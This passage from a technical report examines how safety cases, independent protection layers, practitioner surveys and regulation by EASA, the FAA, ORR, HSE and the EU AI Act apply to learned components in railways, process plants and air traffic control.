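Air traffic control is the reverse case, with monitors but no safe state to fall back on. The short-term conflict alert and TCAS check the traffic whatever the agent does, but the alert needs a controller who can take over at once, and TCAS separates aircraft in the last half-minute without restoring order to the sector. A safety filter could check each clearance before the pilot receives it, but rejecting a clearance is safe only if the earlier clearances keep the aircraft apart without it. As with the column, every permitted state has to leave a safe action available.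 Controllers call this ensured separation. An agent that maintained it would be possible to supervise, but Hawk failed its exam on it.

| Learned component | Independent limit | Fallback | What developers must show about the learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controller on a column** | Shutdown system with its own instruments | Shut the plant down | That it causes few trips and creates no hazard without one |
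| **Driving program on a train** | ETCS speed and route supervision | Brake | Little that concerns safety |
| **Obstacle detector on a train** | None | Brake, but only if the detector asks for it | How often it misses people, in all its operating conditions |
| **Agent issuing clearances** | Conflict alert and TCAS, both late | None that stops the traffic | That its clearances stay safe if no more follow |

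Companies can also limit operations to what the evidence supports. If tests support using a detector only out to 300 metres, a train that brakes at 0.8 m/s² after a three-second delay can run at about 70 km/h and still stop within that range. That speed would be tolerable on some branch lines but far too slow for a main line. An air navigation provider could assign an agent to a quiet sector and require wider spacing between aircraft, so that fewer clearances depend on accurately predicting how fast an aircraft climbs.

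## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

Tests show how a component behaves in the situations that testers chose. The people who work with it also know which procedures nobody follows and which faults have become routine. Researchers can learn this from interviews and questionnaires, which can also show whether staff would accept a new tool. But opinions are poor evidence of how often a system fails. For example, Washington metro drivers surveyed just before the Fort Totten collision would probably have called the signalling safe.

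### Train drivers and technology from cars

Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight people by video for 45 to 75 minutes each. They recruited the participants through ASLEF, the British train drivers' union. The group included drivers with two to 50 years' experience, two people who had designed routes and two union safety officers. The interviewers wanted to test three assumptions they had found in research: that autonomy can transfer from cars to trains, that railways are ready for it, and that railways can measure safety properly.

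All the interviewees considered driving a train fundamentally different from driving a car. The two safety officers explained that a car driver reacts to signals as they appear, whereas a train driver has to know about signals, level crossings and station speeds kilometres ahead. Learning a new route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. Drivers typically need 13 to 18 months to learn their first route.

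Stopping distances support what the practitioners say. A car at motorway speed stops in about 100 metres, but a main-line train needs much longer, so a detector with just enough range for a car would warn the train much too late.

The interviewees liked in-cab aids that help drivers read signs and signals, such as the head-up displays used in aircraft, but they did not think the industry was ready to remove drivers. They generally regarded London's Docklands Light Railway as fully automated, and one called it the end goal, although its trains carry a member of staff. Some opposition to "driverless" trains may therefore be opposition to trains with no staff at all.

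Interviewees also suggested that the industry had solved the problem of trains passing red signals, because training had brought drivers close to the limit of human ability. Hunter and colleagues cite an estimated rate of 1 in 43,000 for passenger drivers, presumably per red signal approached. safe.trAIn's figure for missed obstacles is much worse, but the two are compatible because drivers know where the signals are, while a person on the track appears without notice. The drivers' confidence about signals is therefore well founded, but it is little evidence of how well they detect obstacles, an ability an unattended train would have to match.

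The researchers did not pick the eight at random, and even if they had, unanimous agreement would support only a claim that at least 69 per cent of railway staff agree. A drivers' union has an interest in keeping drivers, and Siemens Mobility, which supported the research, sells automated trains.

Even a small sample can reveal a hazard that designers have overlooked. One safety officer asked whether a driver with four hours between stops can concentrate on the track while needing a toilet. The officer also pointed out that closing a line sends passengers to their cars, where they face more risk, and said nobody discusses this. The same argument applies to obstacle detectors, because some passengers will drive if needless stops make a railway unreliable enough.

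### AI in plants and other workplaces

Between August and November 2024, HSE researchers ran an anonymous survey, mostly through LinkedIn, asking companies seven open questions about their uses of AI, its benefits, difficulties and risks, and their checks and plans. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting database of 247 uses, 150 from the survey and the rest from HSE staff. The researchers excluded another 47 entries as invalid, such as wish lists and general complaints about AI.

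They then used a language model to sort the descriptions into four categories. It classified 84 of 100 checked descriptions correctly. The percentages cover all 14 sectors in the database. Logistics and transport, construction, and manufacturing supplied the most examples, and chemicals also supplied many.

| Category | Share | Uses that bear on process plants | Uses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
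| **Health and safety management** | 25.9% | Drafting risk assessments, helping with hazard and operability studies | Training material, answers to staff questions |
| **Control of plant and equipment** | 21.0% | Setting fill-level limits, monitoring for overpressure | Quarry vehicles, warehouse forklifts, bin lifts |
| **Occupational monitoring** | 16.2% | Detecting leaks, warning against operating a pipeline under maintenance | Checking protective equipment, detecting tired drivers |
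| **Maintenance** | 3.6% | Predicting equipment failures | Inspecting lorries and fairground rides |
| **Other** | 33.2% | Unsorted | Unsorted |

The questions may partly explain the large share for health and safety management. HSE is the safety regulator, its first question put health and safety purposes ahead of productivity and quality, and its examples included hazard detection and safety training. A survey about saving energy would probably have collected more examples of systems that control distillation columns.

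In process plants, software that helps with hazard and operability studies deserves the most attention, even though it does not control any equipment. If it leaves out reverse flow through a pipe and the team does not notice, nobody estimates how often reverse flow happens or designs a shutdown function for it. One respondent claimed over 90 per cent accuracy for safety documents written by the language model GPT-4. At 90 per cent, a risk assessment with 30 entries would contain about three wrong ones. The respondent's company sensibly has managers check every document and does not use the tool for high-risk operations.

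Software that sets fill-level limits directly affects the calculated risk of a vessel bursting. If it raises the level at which an alarm sounds, the company may no longer be justified in claiming a tenfold risk reduction for the operator's response.

Respondents worried about over-reliance, loss of skill, too many alerts, cyberattacks, poor data and decisions that nobody can explain. Their controls included human approval of safety-critical outputs, separate safety systems without AI, testing before use, audits and automatic shutdown. Chambers and colleagues do not report how many companies use each control, which matters because the controls differ greatly in strength. A separate shutdown system works whether or not anyone is paying attention, whereas human approval depends on people, who in experiments often overlook problems that an automated aid misses. Some companies' "third-party" reviewers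 came from another part of the same company.

Some respondents also knew little about the systems they had bought. For computer vision systems, 23.5 per cent of answers about the type of AI were "don't know". A company that doesn't know this would struggle to state the conditions in which its cameras work.

Chambers and colleagues warn that the respondents were self-selected and that the sample does not represent industry. HSE's inspectors can search the database before a visit. It is good evidence that a use exists, but it cannot show how common that use is or whether it has prevented any accidents.

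### Controllers who distrust AI

Cindy Hendrikse, who used to work in air traffic services in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers from several countries for a doctorate in aviation law. *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance* (Hendrikse, 2025) combines this qualitative survey with a review of human factors research and a comparison of British, Dutch and South African law. Most of the controllers did not trust AI or believe it could control traffic without them, and none could say how air traffic management uses AI now.

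According to the University of Cape Town's *UCT study highlights aviation legislation gaps that could impact flight safety* (2025), air traffic systems already use AI. A controller can therefore tell a researcher that they distrust AI and then spend a shift acting on a trained model's forecasts. Some of those surveyed may work in centres with no such tools, and so had none to name. For the rest, the stated distrust has no visible effect on what they do, and neither did the Delft controllers' stated preference for a human adviser. A provider that introduces a learned tool can't count on sceptical controllers to check it, especially if nobody tells them which tool is the learned one.

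The survey is more useful on everyday practice. In an article on allAfrica, Hendrikse writes that most of the controllers said their automated systems did not work together, and that they worked around the limits with non-standard procedures. She links these workarounds to incidents such as reduced separation. The controllers also said they follow official procedures even when those are inaccurate. People who do both are used to a gap between the written procedures and how the system works in practice. An assessor who reads only the manual would miss this gap, as would a developer who trained a model on the assumption that controllers follow the manual.

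Her thesis abstract attributes complacency, over-reliance and fading manual skills to the research literature, whereas her article and the university's statement present them as survey findings. Other researchers' experiments provide evidence of these problems in either case, but counting the survey as further evidence could count the same findings twice.

### Rising incidents in South Africa

The allAfrica article also reports that accidents and incidents rose in South Africa while the country's air navigation provider, ATNS, was introducing automated systems. In 2021–2022, reported general aviation accidents rose by 69 per cent over the previous year and incidents by 77 per cent. Controllers' incident and confidential hazard reports rose significantly in 2023–2024. Hendrikse asks why incidents increased if the technology was supposed to improve safety, and answers that technology alone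 does not explain the increase.

The figures show only that the two things happened in the same period. General aviation is mostly private and light aircraft, which often fly without a controller separating them. The comparison year also fell during the pandemic. If pilots flew 40 per cent fewer hours that year and then returned to normal, accidents would rise by 67 per cent even if the rate per hour stayed the same. Controllers' reports may have increased later because there were more hazards or because controllers were more willing to report them.

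Panchia's *Aviation crisis* (2025) describes controllers leaving ATNS for better pay abroad, recruits who needed 18 months to three years to become fully operational, and years of neglected equipment. In 2024 the regulator suspended 326 instrument flight procedures because ATNS had not filed the required reviews on time. Financial Mail's *How deep are the cracks at ATNS?* (2026) reports that a ministerial investigation found weak safety management. ATNS says its staffing is above the required threshold and that it never compromised safety margins.

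To separate the effect of automation from these explanations, researchers would need the rate of incidents per flight hour at each centre before and after it changed systems, and the rates over the same period at centres that had not yet changed. Interviews could help them decide which incidents to examine.

### The same automation with and without a failure

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) analyses 231 responses to an online survey by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, which ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024. About three-quarters of the respondents worked directly with AI, and 17 per cent worked for national regulators. They rated eight hypothetical scenarios from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance, and the average was 4.4. According to Dron, in *Sector Specialists Wary About AI Impact, EASA Survey Reveals*, EASA released the results on 4 September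 2025, about 20 months after the survey closed.

According to the summary, two-thirds of respondents did not accept at least one scenario, but the detailed count is 171 of 231, or 74 per cent. Neither figure means much, because each respondent was offered eight scenarios and so had eight chances to object. If people rejected each scenario independently with a probability of 20 per cent, 83 per cent of them would reject at least one.

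Two of the scenarios are set in air traffic control in 2035, where software finds conflicts and issues clearances to pilots by synthetic speech. In one, a human planner coordinates traffic entering and leaving the sector, and 58 per cent of those who answered would accept working with the software, while 20 per cent would not. In the other, a controller supervises, steps in about once a year and practises in a simulator every three months. A cyberattack then disables the software on a busy day. Asked whether they accepted that they were ready to take over, 33 per cent answered positively and 49 per cent negatively.

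Berlenga interprets the low score as discomfort with AI replacing controllers, but the questions were about respondents' confidence in their own skills. The answers give an informal estimate of whether the human backup would work, and about half of respondents thought it would not. A provider that quoted only the 58 per cent would be citing approval of the system under normal conditions.

Most of the respondents were probably not controllers, so they were imagining the job as well as the failure. Their proposed remedies differed widely. Some wanted practice at least twice a year, which is less than the scenario already provides, and others wanted controllers to work manually half the time. A survey can't establish how often controllers need to practice, because that requires experiments measuring how fast the skill fades.

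### What regulators ask for, and which worries recur

On 2 September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including HSE, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Rail Safety and Standards Board, met researchers in Manchester for a one-day workshop on inspection robots. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, who describe the workshop in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), asked the six bodies what makes such robots hard to assure, what evidence they expect, and how a safety case should differ from one for equipment that people operate. Groups then worked through examples such as a vehicle that looks for landslips beside a railway.

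The participants wanted evidence for fallback modes as well as normal operation, a clear statement of assumptions, simulation backed by physical trials, and tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. They also wanted proof that human operators can intervene when needed. The EASA respondents' doubts suggest that this proof will be the hardest to supply in air traffic control. For autonomous robots, the participants said the argument must also cover events a person would otherwise handle, such as a trespasser in the robot's way. The group with a nuclear example wanted to limit safety claims to the autonomous parts and use hardware to compensate for software errors.

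These are expectations voiced at a meeting, not formal requirements. The organisers grouped the answers by theme to keep them anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether the aviation or the workplace regulator asked for a given kind of evidence. The robots are also small and can usually stop, unlike the aircraft in an air traffic control sector.

| Worry | Railway interviews | HSE's survey | Air traffic surveys | Regulators' workshop |
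|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill** | Route knowledge takes months to build | Staff lose expertise by relying on AI | Controllers could not take over after a failure | Operators lose track of the situation |
| **Explanation** | Not a main theme | Harder to validate systems and investigate accidents | Wanted before people team up with AI | Users need to understand decisions |
| **Data** | Not a main theme | Poor or missing data, the commonest difficulty | Privacy of personal and performance data | Accuracy of sensors and processing |
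| **Accountability** | Opposition to blaming individuals | Legal uncertainty, mainly over data protection | The provider before the controller | Who is liable when the robot fails |

Practitioners often use the same word for different worries. When they raised concerns about data, companies that responded to HSE mostly meant that it was too poor to train or run a system, while many EASA respondents feared that an employer would use recordings of their work against them. Cleaner data would solve the companies' problem but could add to the EASA respondents' fears.

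Accountability comes up everywhere, but practitioners agree about it less than the table suggests. When EASA asked who should be accountable if the software caused a loss of separation, 39 per cent chose the air navigation provider, 27 per cent the authority that approved it and 6 per cent the human planner. The workshop's list of challenges includes "making operators responsible for AI use", but it is unclear whether "operators" means companies or the people at the desk. Staff who expect to be blamed have a reason not to report the software's mistakes, and a developer needs those reports more than anything else after the system enters service.

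Some concerns were specific to one sector. Only the railway interviewees focused on old embankments and drivers' working conditions, because a train depends on hundreds of kilometres of structures that its own sensors can't inspect. Using AI to draft hazard studies matters most in process plants, where the study determines which shutdown functions the plant has. Air traffic respondents repeatedly raised manual practice.

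## Safety cases and the regulators who accept them

A safety case is the usual way to bring together practitioners' doubts, test results and service records for the decision-maker. The company that wants to use a system argues that it is acceptably safe in a defined setting, attaches the evidence, and submits the case to someone outside the project. Sectors and countries differ over whether the law requires a safety case and whether anyone must approve it before the equipment is used.

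### From an oil platform to railways and airspace

On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its relief valve for maintenance. The pump and the valve had separate work permits, and the night shift knew only of the pump's. Light fuel leaked past the loose cover fitted in place of the valve and exploded. Neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump oil into the pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. The disaster killed 167 people.

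Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case for every platform. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules, which an operator could follow without working out what a large fire would do to its platform. Under regulations from 1992, nobody may operate an offshore platform in British waters until HSE has accepted its safety case. Operators of the largest onshore chemical sites have had a similar duty since 1984, but the regulator examines their safety reports without formally accepting them.

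Safety cases reached British railways through privatisation, which divided one organisation into many companies. From 1994 each train operator had to write a case, and Railtrack, which owned the track, accepted it. After 31 people died in the Ladbroke Grove collision in 1999, the Health and Safety Executive took over accepting the cases. In 2006 the government replaced these company-wide cases with safety certificates, which depend on how well a company manages safety. Signalling suppliers still write a safety case for each product and each installation, because the European standard for signalling equipment requires one.

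Air traffic providers mostly write safety cases for changes. Before European controllers began separating high-flying aircraft by 1,000 feet in 2002, Eurocontrol published a safety case built around the target level of safety for that spacing. Under current EU rules, a provider has to assess the safety of any change to its equipment, procedures or staffing, and the national authority decides whether to review the assessment. Britain's regulator used similar discretion when it chose not to audit upgrades to the NATS flight planning system that failed in 2023.

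### Paperwork and favourable evidence

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the type about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident for the government, reported in 2009 that the company had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. Most of the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, so they treated the case as paperwork. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without checking it properly.

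Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind the STAMP accident model, raised a more general objection in a 2011 paper. She argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and she wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe. She also pointed out that hardly anyone had compared accident rates with and without safety cases, which would be difficult because countries that adopted safety cases usually changed their inspectors and laws at the same time.

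A careful safety case can miss a critical fault. The operator of Tank 912 at Buncefield had to write a safety report because of the amount of fuel on the site, but no regulator reading it in an office could have noticed that a test lever was missing its padlock.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of this and propose two remedies. The first is to write the doubts into the case. Bloomfield and Rushby call such doubts defeaters and want the people who write the case to search for them and answer each one. In eliminative argumentation, a related method from Carnegie Mellon University, engineers state their confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. Eight out of ten is more informative than "acceptably safe", but the count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, and engineers can raise it by listing doubts they already know how to answer.

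The second remedy is an assessor who did not build the system and gains nothing from its approval. Nominal independence was not enough in the Nimrod case, so the assessor also needs the time, skill and authority to refuse approval. The two remedies work best together because the assessor can add doubts that the authors did not list.

Even a small doubt can dominate the numbers. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a shutdown function fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and knows nothing about how it performs otherwise. In the worst case it would then always fail, so the probability that it fails on the next demand could be as high as

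0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

The calculated failures contribute 0.001 to this total, and the 1 per cent doubt contributes 0.01, ten times as much. A function whose calculated failures put it on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 therefore falls in the SIL 1 band. Reducing the calculated part to zero would change the result little.

### Methods from York for learned components

Researchers at the University of York have developed methods for building safety cases for systems that learn. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published in 2021, covers a single learned component in six stages. For an obstacle detector, the developers would:

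1. take a safety requirement from the train's design, such as detecting a person between the rails at 300 metres
2. turn it into requirements that they can test on the network, such as the number of consecutive frames it may miss, and in what weather
3. state what data they need and show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced
4. train the network and justify their choices
5. test it on data that the people who trained it have not used
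6. install it in the train and check that the assumptions from the first stage still hold

Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, so an assessor can trace a claim about the train back to a set of images.

AMLAS starts from a safety requirement that may itself be wrong. A detector could meet a 300-metre detection requirement on a train that needs 400 metres to stop. SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), from 2022, therefore covers the whole system in eight stages. The first four define the operating conditions, find hazardous scenarios, decide how the system will operate safely and derive safety requirements from that. The other four cover the design, hazardous failures, what the system does outside its operating conditions, and verification. AMLAS then applies to any learned component in the design.

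The railway version is called SACRED. Hunter, McDermid and Burton developed it with support from Siemens Mobility and describe it in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024). They had in mind a proposed driverless light-rail system in Berlin. Since the train did not exist, they aimed to produce an initial safety case that could show whether the idea was feasible before anyone spent heavily on it.

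SACRED has seven steps. Engineers first describe the railway and its operating conditions, then list hazards and mark each as physical or digital. A person on the track is a physical hazard, and the network's failure to represent that person correctly is a digital one. Engineers check the list against accident reports and interviews with drivers. They then rank the hazards and, if the interviews revealed new ones, revise the description. They plan responses to failures, compare the design with existing technology, and finish with a safe operating concept, which states the limits within which the train may run.

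The third step is the most useful addition, because drivers know about hazards that no image set includes. But unlike SACE, the method has no separate verification step, so a company that completes SACRED has a plan for a safety case and little evidence that the detector works. Hunter and colleagues also leave the distinction between physical and digital hazards for later work, and another team would have difficulty applying it consistently until it is defined more fully.

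Their argument against relying on average performance is stronger. Suppose a detector finds the person in 9,950 of 10,000 test images, or 99.5 per cent. That may be acceptable if the 50 misses are spread evenly. But if all 50 are images of people lying between the rails, and the test set has no other such images, the detector misses everyone who has collapsed on the track. A developer would therefore need 300 encounters for each such class to support a 1 per cent miss rate, or 6,000 for 20 classes.

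### One argument applied to three systems

A safety case can run to thousands of pages, but its core is a claim, the reasons for believing it, evidence for each reason, and the doubt that remains. If the claim needs three reasons to hold, and the assessor's doubts about them are d₁, d₂ and d₃, the confidence in the claim is at least

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

whether or not the doubts are related. With doubts of 5, 5 and 20 per cent, the assessor can be at least 70 per cent confident. Removing all doubt about the two strong reasons raises that to 80 per cent, and so does halving the doubt about the weak one. Developers tend to do the first, because they already know how to test brakes.

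The three arguments below use the evidence from earlier sections. The weakest reason in each is marked.

| | Obstacle detection on a driverless regional train | Learned control of a distillation column | Conflict-resolution advice to controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The train hits no more people than a train with a driver on the same line | The column is no more likely to burst or overflow than the company's target allows | Aircraft lose separation no more often than without the advice |
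| **Reason 1** | The detector finds a person within stopping distance as often as a driver does **(weakest)** | The shutdown system has its own instruments and works whatever the controller does | The advice is seldom unsafe |
| **Evidence for 1** | Simulated encounters, few real ones | Drawings, wiring checks, proof tests | Simulator exams and replays of real traffic |
| **Reason 2** | The train brakes whenever the detector reports a person | The controller causes no more upsets than the calculation assumes | The controller rejects unsafe advice **(weakest)** |
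| **Evidence for 2** | Brake tests, ordinary railway engineering | Counts of trips and manual takeovers | Experiments in which all or most of the advice was sound |
| **Reason 3** | The train slows or stops outside its operating conditions | Every serious hazard has a trip or a physical limit **(weakest)** | The controller can continue without the adviser |
| **Evidence for 3** | Monitors for weather, speed and unfamiliar images | The hazard and operability study | Regular practice without it |
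| **Remaining doubt** | Rare postures, lighting and weather | Combinations of conditions that operators never used | Trust that grows with months of good advice |

For the train, the gap between simulated and real images that safe.trAIn left open weakens the first reason. The direct remedy is to stage encounters on real track with dummies, and to have drivers attempt them too. At 20 a night, 300 encounters take 15 nights, and repeating them for ten combinations of weather, light and posture takes 150. A large supplier could do this once but would not want to repeat it after each retraining. If the company cannot supply this evidence, it can reduce the claim by running the train more slowly or fencing more of the line.

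The weakest reason in the argument for the column depends on a complete list of hazards, which is harder to achieve with a learned controller than with a conventional one. A hazard study based on normal operating habits may omit situations that arise when an agent moves valves in unexpected ways, as the agent at ENEOS did. The company can repeat the study, asking what happens if each valve the controller can reach moves to its worst position at the worst time. Any hazard without protection then needs a trip or a mechanical stop on the valve. A column has few such valves, so its argument is the easiest of the three to complete. The second reason is also uncertain, but the company can assume more upsets than it expects and build a more reliable shutdown function.

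In air traffic control, the second reason relies most on people. If a centre's adviser made 5,000 proposals a day and 1 in 10,000 were unsafe, it would make one unsafe proposal every two days. Controllers who rejected 90 per cent of the unsafe proposals would accept one every 20 days, and controllers who rejected half would accept one every four days. The Delft experiments do not show which rejection rate is closer to the real one, and finding out would take more controllers than most providers can spare.

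The provider can rely less on this reason if a separate program checks that every proposal ensures separation before the controller sees it. The program can withhold a doubtful proposal with little disruption, because the controller is still responsible for separating the aircraft and, as long as they stay in practice, knows how to do it. An agent that issues clearances itself would not have this fallback, so the argument for an adviser does not apply to it.

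### Aviation rules in Europe and the United States

EASA has gone furthest towards rules for machine-learning components. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and two of EASA's levels of AI. Level 1 AI assists people with information or decisions, while Level 2 AI works with them and may take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.

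A second proposal is to connect these general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA says it intends to amend the regulations on air traffic services, controller licensing and ground equipment, among others. According to AVweb, public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. The first proposal shows what EASA is likely to ask for, but an air traffic provider cannot yet obtain approval under it.

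In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that its first framework restricts how critical an AI system may be and prohibits learning during operation, so developers have to train offline and introduce each new version as a controlled change. Test results are easier to interpret because they belong to a fixed version. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or trace their processing. Applied literally, these positions would exclude most deep neural networks and the automatic decisions allowed at Level 2.

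On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released the third issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. This guidance now extends to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Much of the research described earlier needs this extension. One of the advisers in the Delft trials used reinforcement learning, which the 2025 proposal leaves out. The two Project Bluebird agents are not learned components, but EASA's definition of AI covers both because it includes expert systems and search and optimisation methods, according to Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Bluebird's regulator is Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, so EASA's rules would not bind the project.

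In a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions a regulator might ask an applicant. They cover the system's task and limits, the data, validation in abnormal and extreme conditions, whether the human role is realistic, and how the company will notice declining performance. EASA states that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, which fits the experiments on supervision. It also proposes a sensible test for AI used as a tool. The tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on that output. By that test, a language model that helps with a hazard study needs qualification unless the team would independently find any hazards it missed.

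In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA prefers to work through existing rules and industry standards, starting with low-risk uses. It distinguishes learned software, which is fixed before use, from learning software, which keeps changing in service. EASA and the FAA therefore agree on the main technical restriction, and European and American engineers are preparing a common standard for developing machine learning in aviation.

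Air traffic regulators in the United States and Europe differ in their independence from the services they oversee. The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, which a separate office within the agency oversees. Lawmakers who questioned the SMART planning tool requested safety evaluations from the FAA, which had bought it. European law separates providers from the authorities that oversee them. This does not guarantee a good review, as the unaudited NATS upgrades show, but it makes somebody outside the provider responsible for rejecting inadequate safety cases.

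### Railway authorisation in the EU and Britain

EU law requires an authorisation before a new type of train can enter service. The EU's railway agency issues it for trains that will run in several countries. For a train that will run in only one, the applicant can choose between the agency and the national safety authority. The manufacturer collects certificates from outside bodies. One checks the train against European technical specifications, and another checks it against any national rules. For a significant change, a third checks whether the company has followed the common safety method. The train operator needs its own safety certificate.

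This arrangement gives railways the most outside examination of the three sectors, but no ready-made specification exists for a learned obstacle detector. The European specifications cover automatic driving with a driver in the cab, so for a driverless train on an open line, an applicant would have to propose an innovative solution or justify the detector through its own risk assessment. The independent assessor would then have no agreed way to resolve the difficulties described earlier, including a software standard that does not recommend AI.

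Britain keeps a similar structure under its own regulations. In its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), published on 29 May, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) rules out new technology-specific requirements and states that its role is "not to regulate AI itself". Companies must instead manage digital risks under their existing duties, as they do other risks. The plan contains six actions with target dates between the summer of 2026 and March 2027. ORR's *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026) promised the first, a Digital Safety Strategy with a chapter on the main risks, by the end of September. New guidance on how the law applies to AI was due by the end of December.

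Guidance may help more than expected, because a review of the main railway safety regulations found that few people in the industry knew about the standards and guidance already available. But ORR's plan does not specify how many pedestrians a detector may miss or what evidence would show that it meets that limit. ORR plans to learn from industry trials in infrastructure maintenance, timetabling and network operations, none of which requires a machine to recognise a person on the track.

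ORR also plans to study the use of AI in authorisation. Applicants could use it to produce evidence of compliance, assessment bodies to review that evidence, and ORR to examine the application. This could speed up a slow process, but if all three use the same language model and it overlooks the same gap each time, their checks would no longer be independent. ORR would need to know which tools each party used, much as a plant assessor checks whether backup safety systems share a power supply.

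### Rules for plants in Britain and the United States

British workplace safety law sets goals and leaves companies to choose how to meet them, so HSE can apply it to a learned controller without amendment. The company that creates a risk must assess it and reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, and this includes the risk of a cyberattack. HSE wants AI to become a risk that companies manage like any other, and plans new guidance in 2026/27.

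The approach suits plants because a company can justify a learned controller mainly through the conventional shutdown system around it. It is harder on companies that want to know in advance what will satisfy HSE. There is no established good practice to compare a novel system with, and the first company to install one learns what HSE expects partly from inspections. HSE and ORR can share lessons between their sectors through a group of British safety regulators that discusses AI, for which ORR provides the secretariat.

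HSE has also examined how AI interacts with process safety at major hazard sites, with support from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In a statement available at the end of 2025, HSE said the institute's funding was for a feasibility study on AI in the supply chains of net-zero technologies. If that is the same project, its results may apply more to new hydrogen or carbon capture plants than to old refineries. Neither description of the work includes findings, so the research does not yet help a company decide whether its operators can supervise an AI adviser.

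In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required a process safety programme at plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals since 1992. The company has to analyse the hazards and update the analysis at least every five years, test its safety equipment, review changes before making them, and audit its own compliance every three years. OSHA accepts the American version of IEC 61511 as good practice for shutdown systems. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel programme to protect people outside the plant. A plant does not need a regulator to accept a safety case before it starts operating.

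After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, staff at the Chemical Safety Board proposed safety cases for the state's refineries. California instead adopted stricter process safety rules in 2017.

Under OSHA's rule on changes, a company doesn't have to review a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification. A new valve of the same type qualifies, but a retrained network cannot easily qualify because no complete specification exists for it to satisfy. A cautious company would therefore put each retraining through the full review, including an update of the operators' training, even without a special OSHA rule for AI. A less cautious company could argue that its controller only has to keep the level between two limits, and that the retrained version does.

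### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It applies them differently across the three sectors. The routes below are from the version adopted in 2024, and the dates are from a later amendment.

| Use | How the Act applies | Date |
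|---|---|---|
| **Air traffic equipment** | The requirements enter through aviation rules | Depends on the aviation rules |
| **Trains and signalling** | The requirements enter through railway rules | Depends on the railway rules |
| **Safety components of pressure vessels and equipment for explosive atmospheres** | The supplier has to meet the Act directly if the equipment needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
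| **Safety components in the supply of gas, heating, electricity or water** | The supplier has to meet the Act directly | 2 December 2027 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The original dates for the last two rows were August 2027 and August 2026, so suppliers gained 12 and 16 months.

The AI Act instructs EU lawmakers to take its requirements into account when they write rules for aviation and railways. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response, to cover the areas of aviation that the Act names and to prepare for others. Railways have no equivalent proposal for AI, so the Act's effect on an obstacle detector depends on the next revisions of the railway specifications.

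Petrochemical plants are not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, although gas supply is. A learned controller on a distillation column would fall under the Act's high-risk rules mainly if it counted as a safety component of pressure equipment. The 2024 definition covers components that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A company would therefore have a weak case for excluding a controller installed only to save steam if its failure could burst the vessel, although a separate shutdown system would strengthen that case. Regulators will have to decide how far such protection changes the classification, and that decision will matter more to plants than the Act's postponed dates.

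### Independent protection layers outside plants

Some practices may be worth moving from one sector to another. The fairest test is whether the conditions that make a practice work in its original sector also exist in the new one.

An independent protection layer works in a plant because it can measure the danger separately. A second level switch does not depend on the first transmitter, and closing a valve doesn't require anyone's agreement. Railways already have such a layer for speed and routes, where ETCS supervises the train whether a person or a computer is driving. For obstacles, the second layer has to detect the same person by other means. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 person in 100, and a fifth of each device's misses are caused by fog that makes both fail at once. Together they miss about 1 person in 500, only five times better than one device alone.

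The practice therefore fails when the conditions that defeat the first layer also defeat the second. In air traffic control, a layer must also act in time. A short-term conflict alert may be independent of an AI adviser and still come too late for a controller who has lost track of the traffic. Before claiming credit for a layer, a company outside the process industry should remove each sensor, person and power supply from the design on paper and see which layers fail without it. It should then check that the remaining layers have time to act.

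### Independent assessment and safe states outside railways

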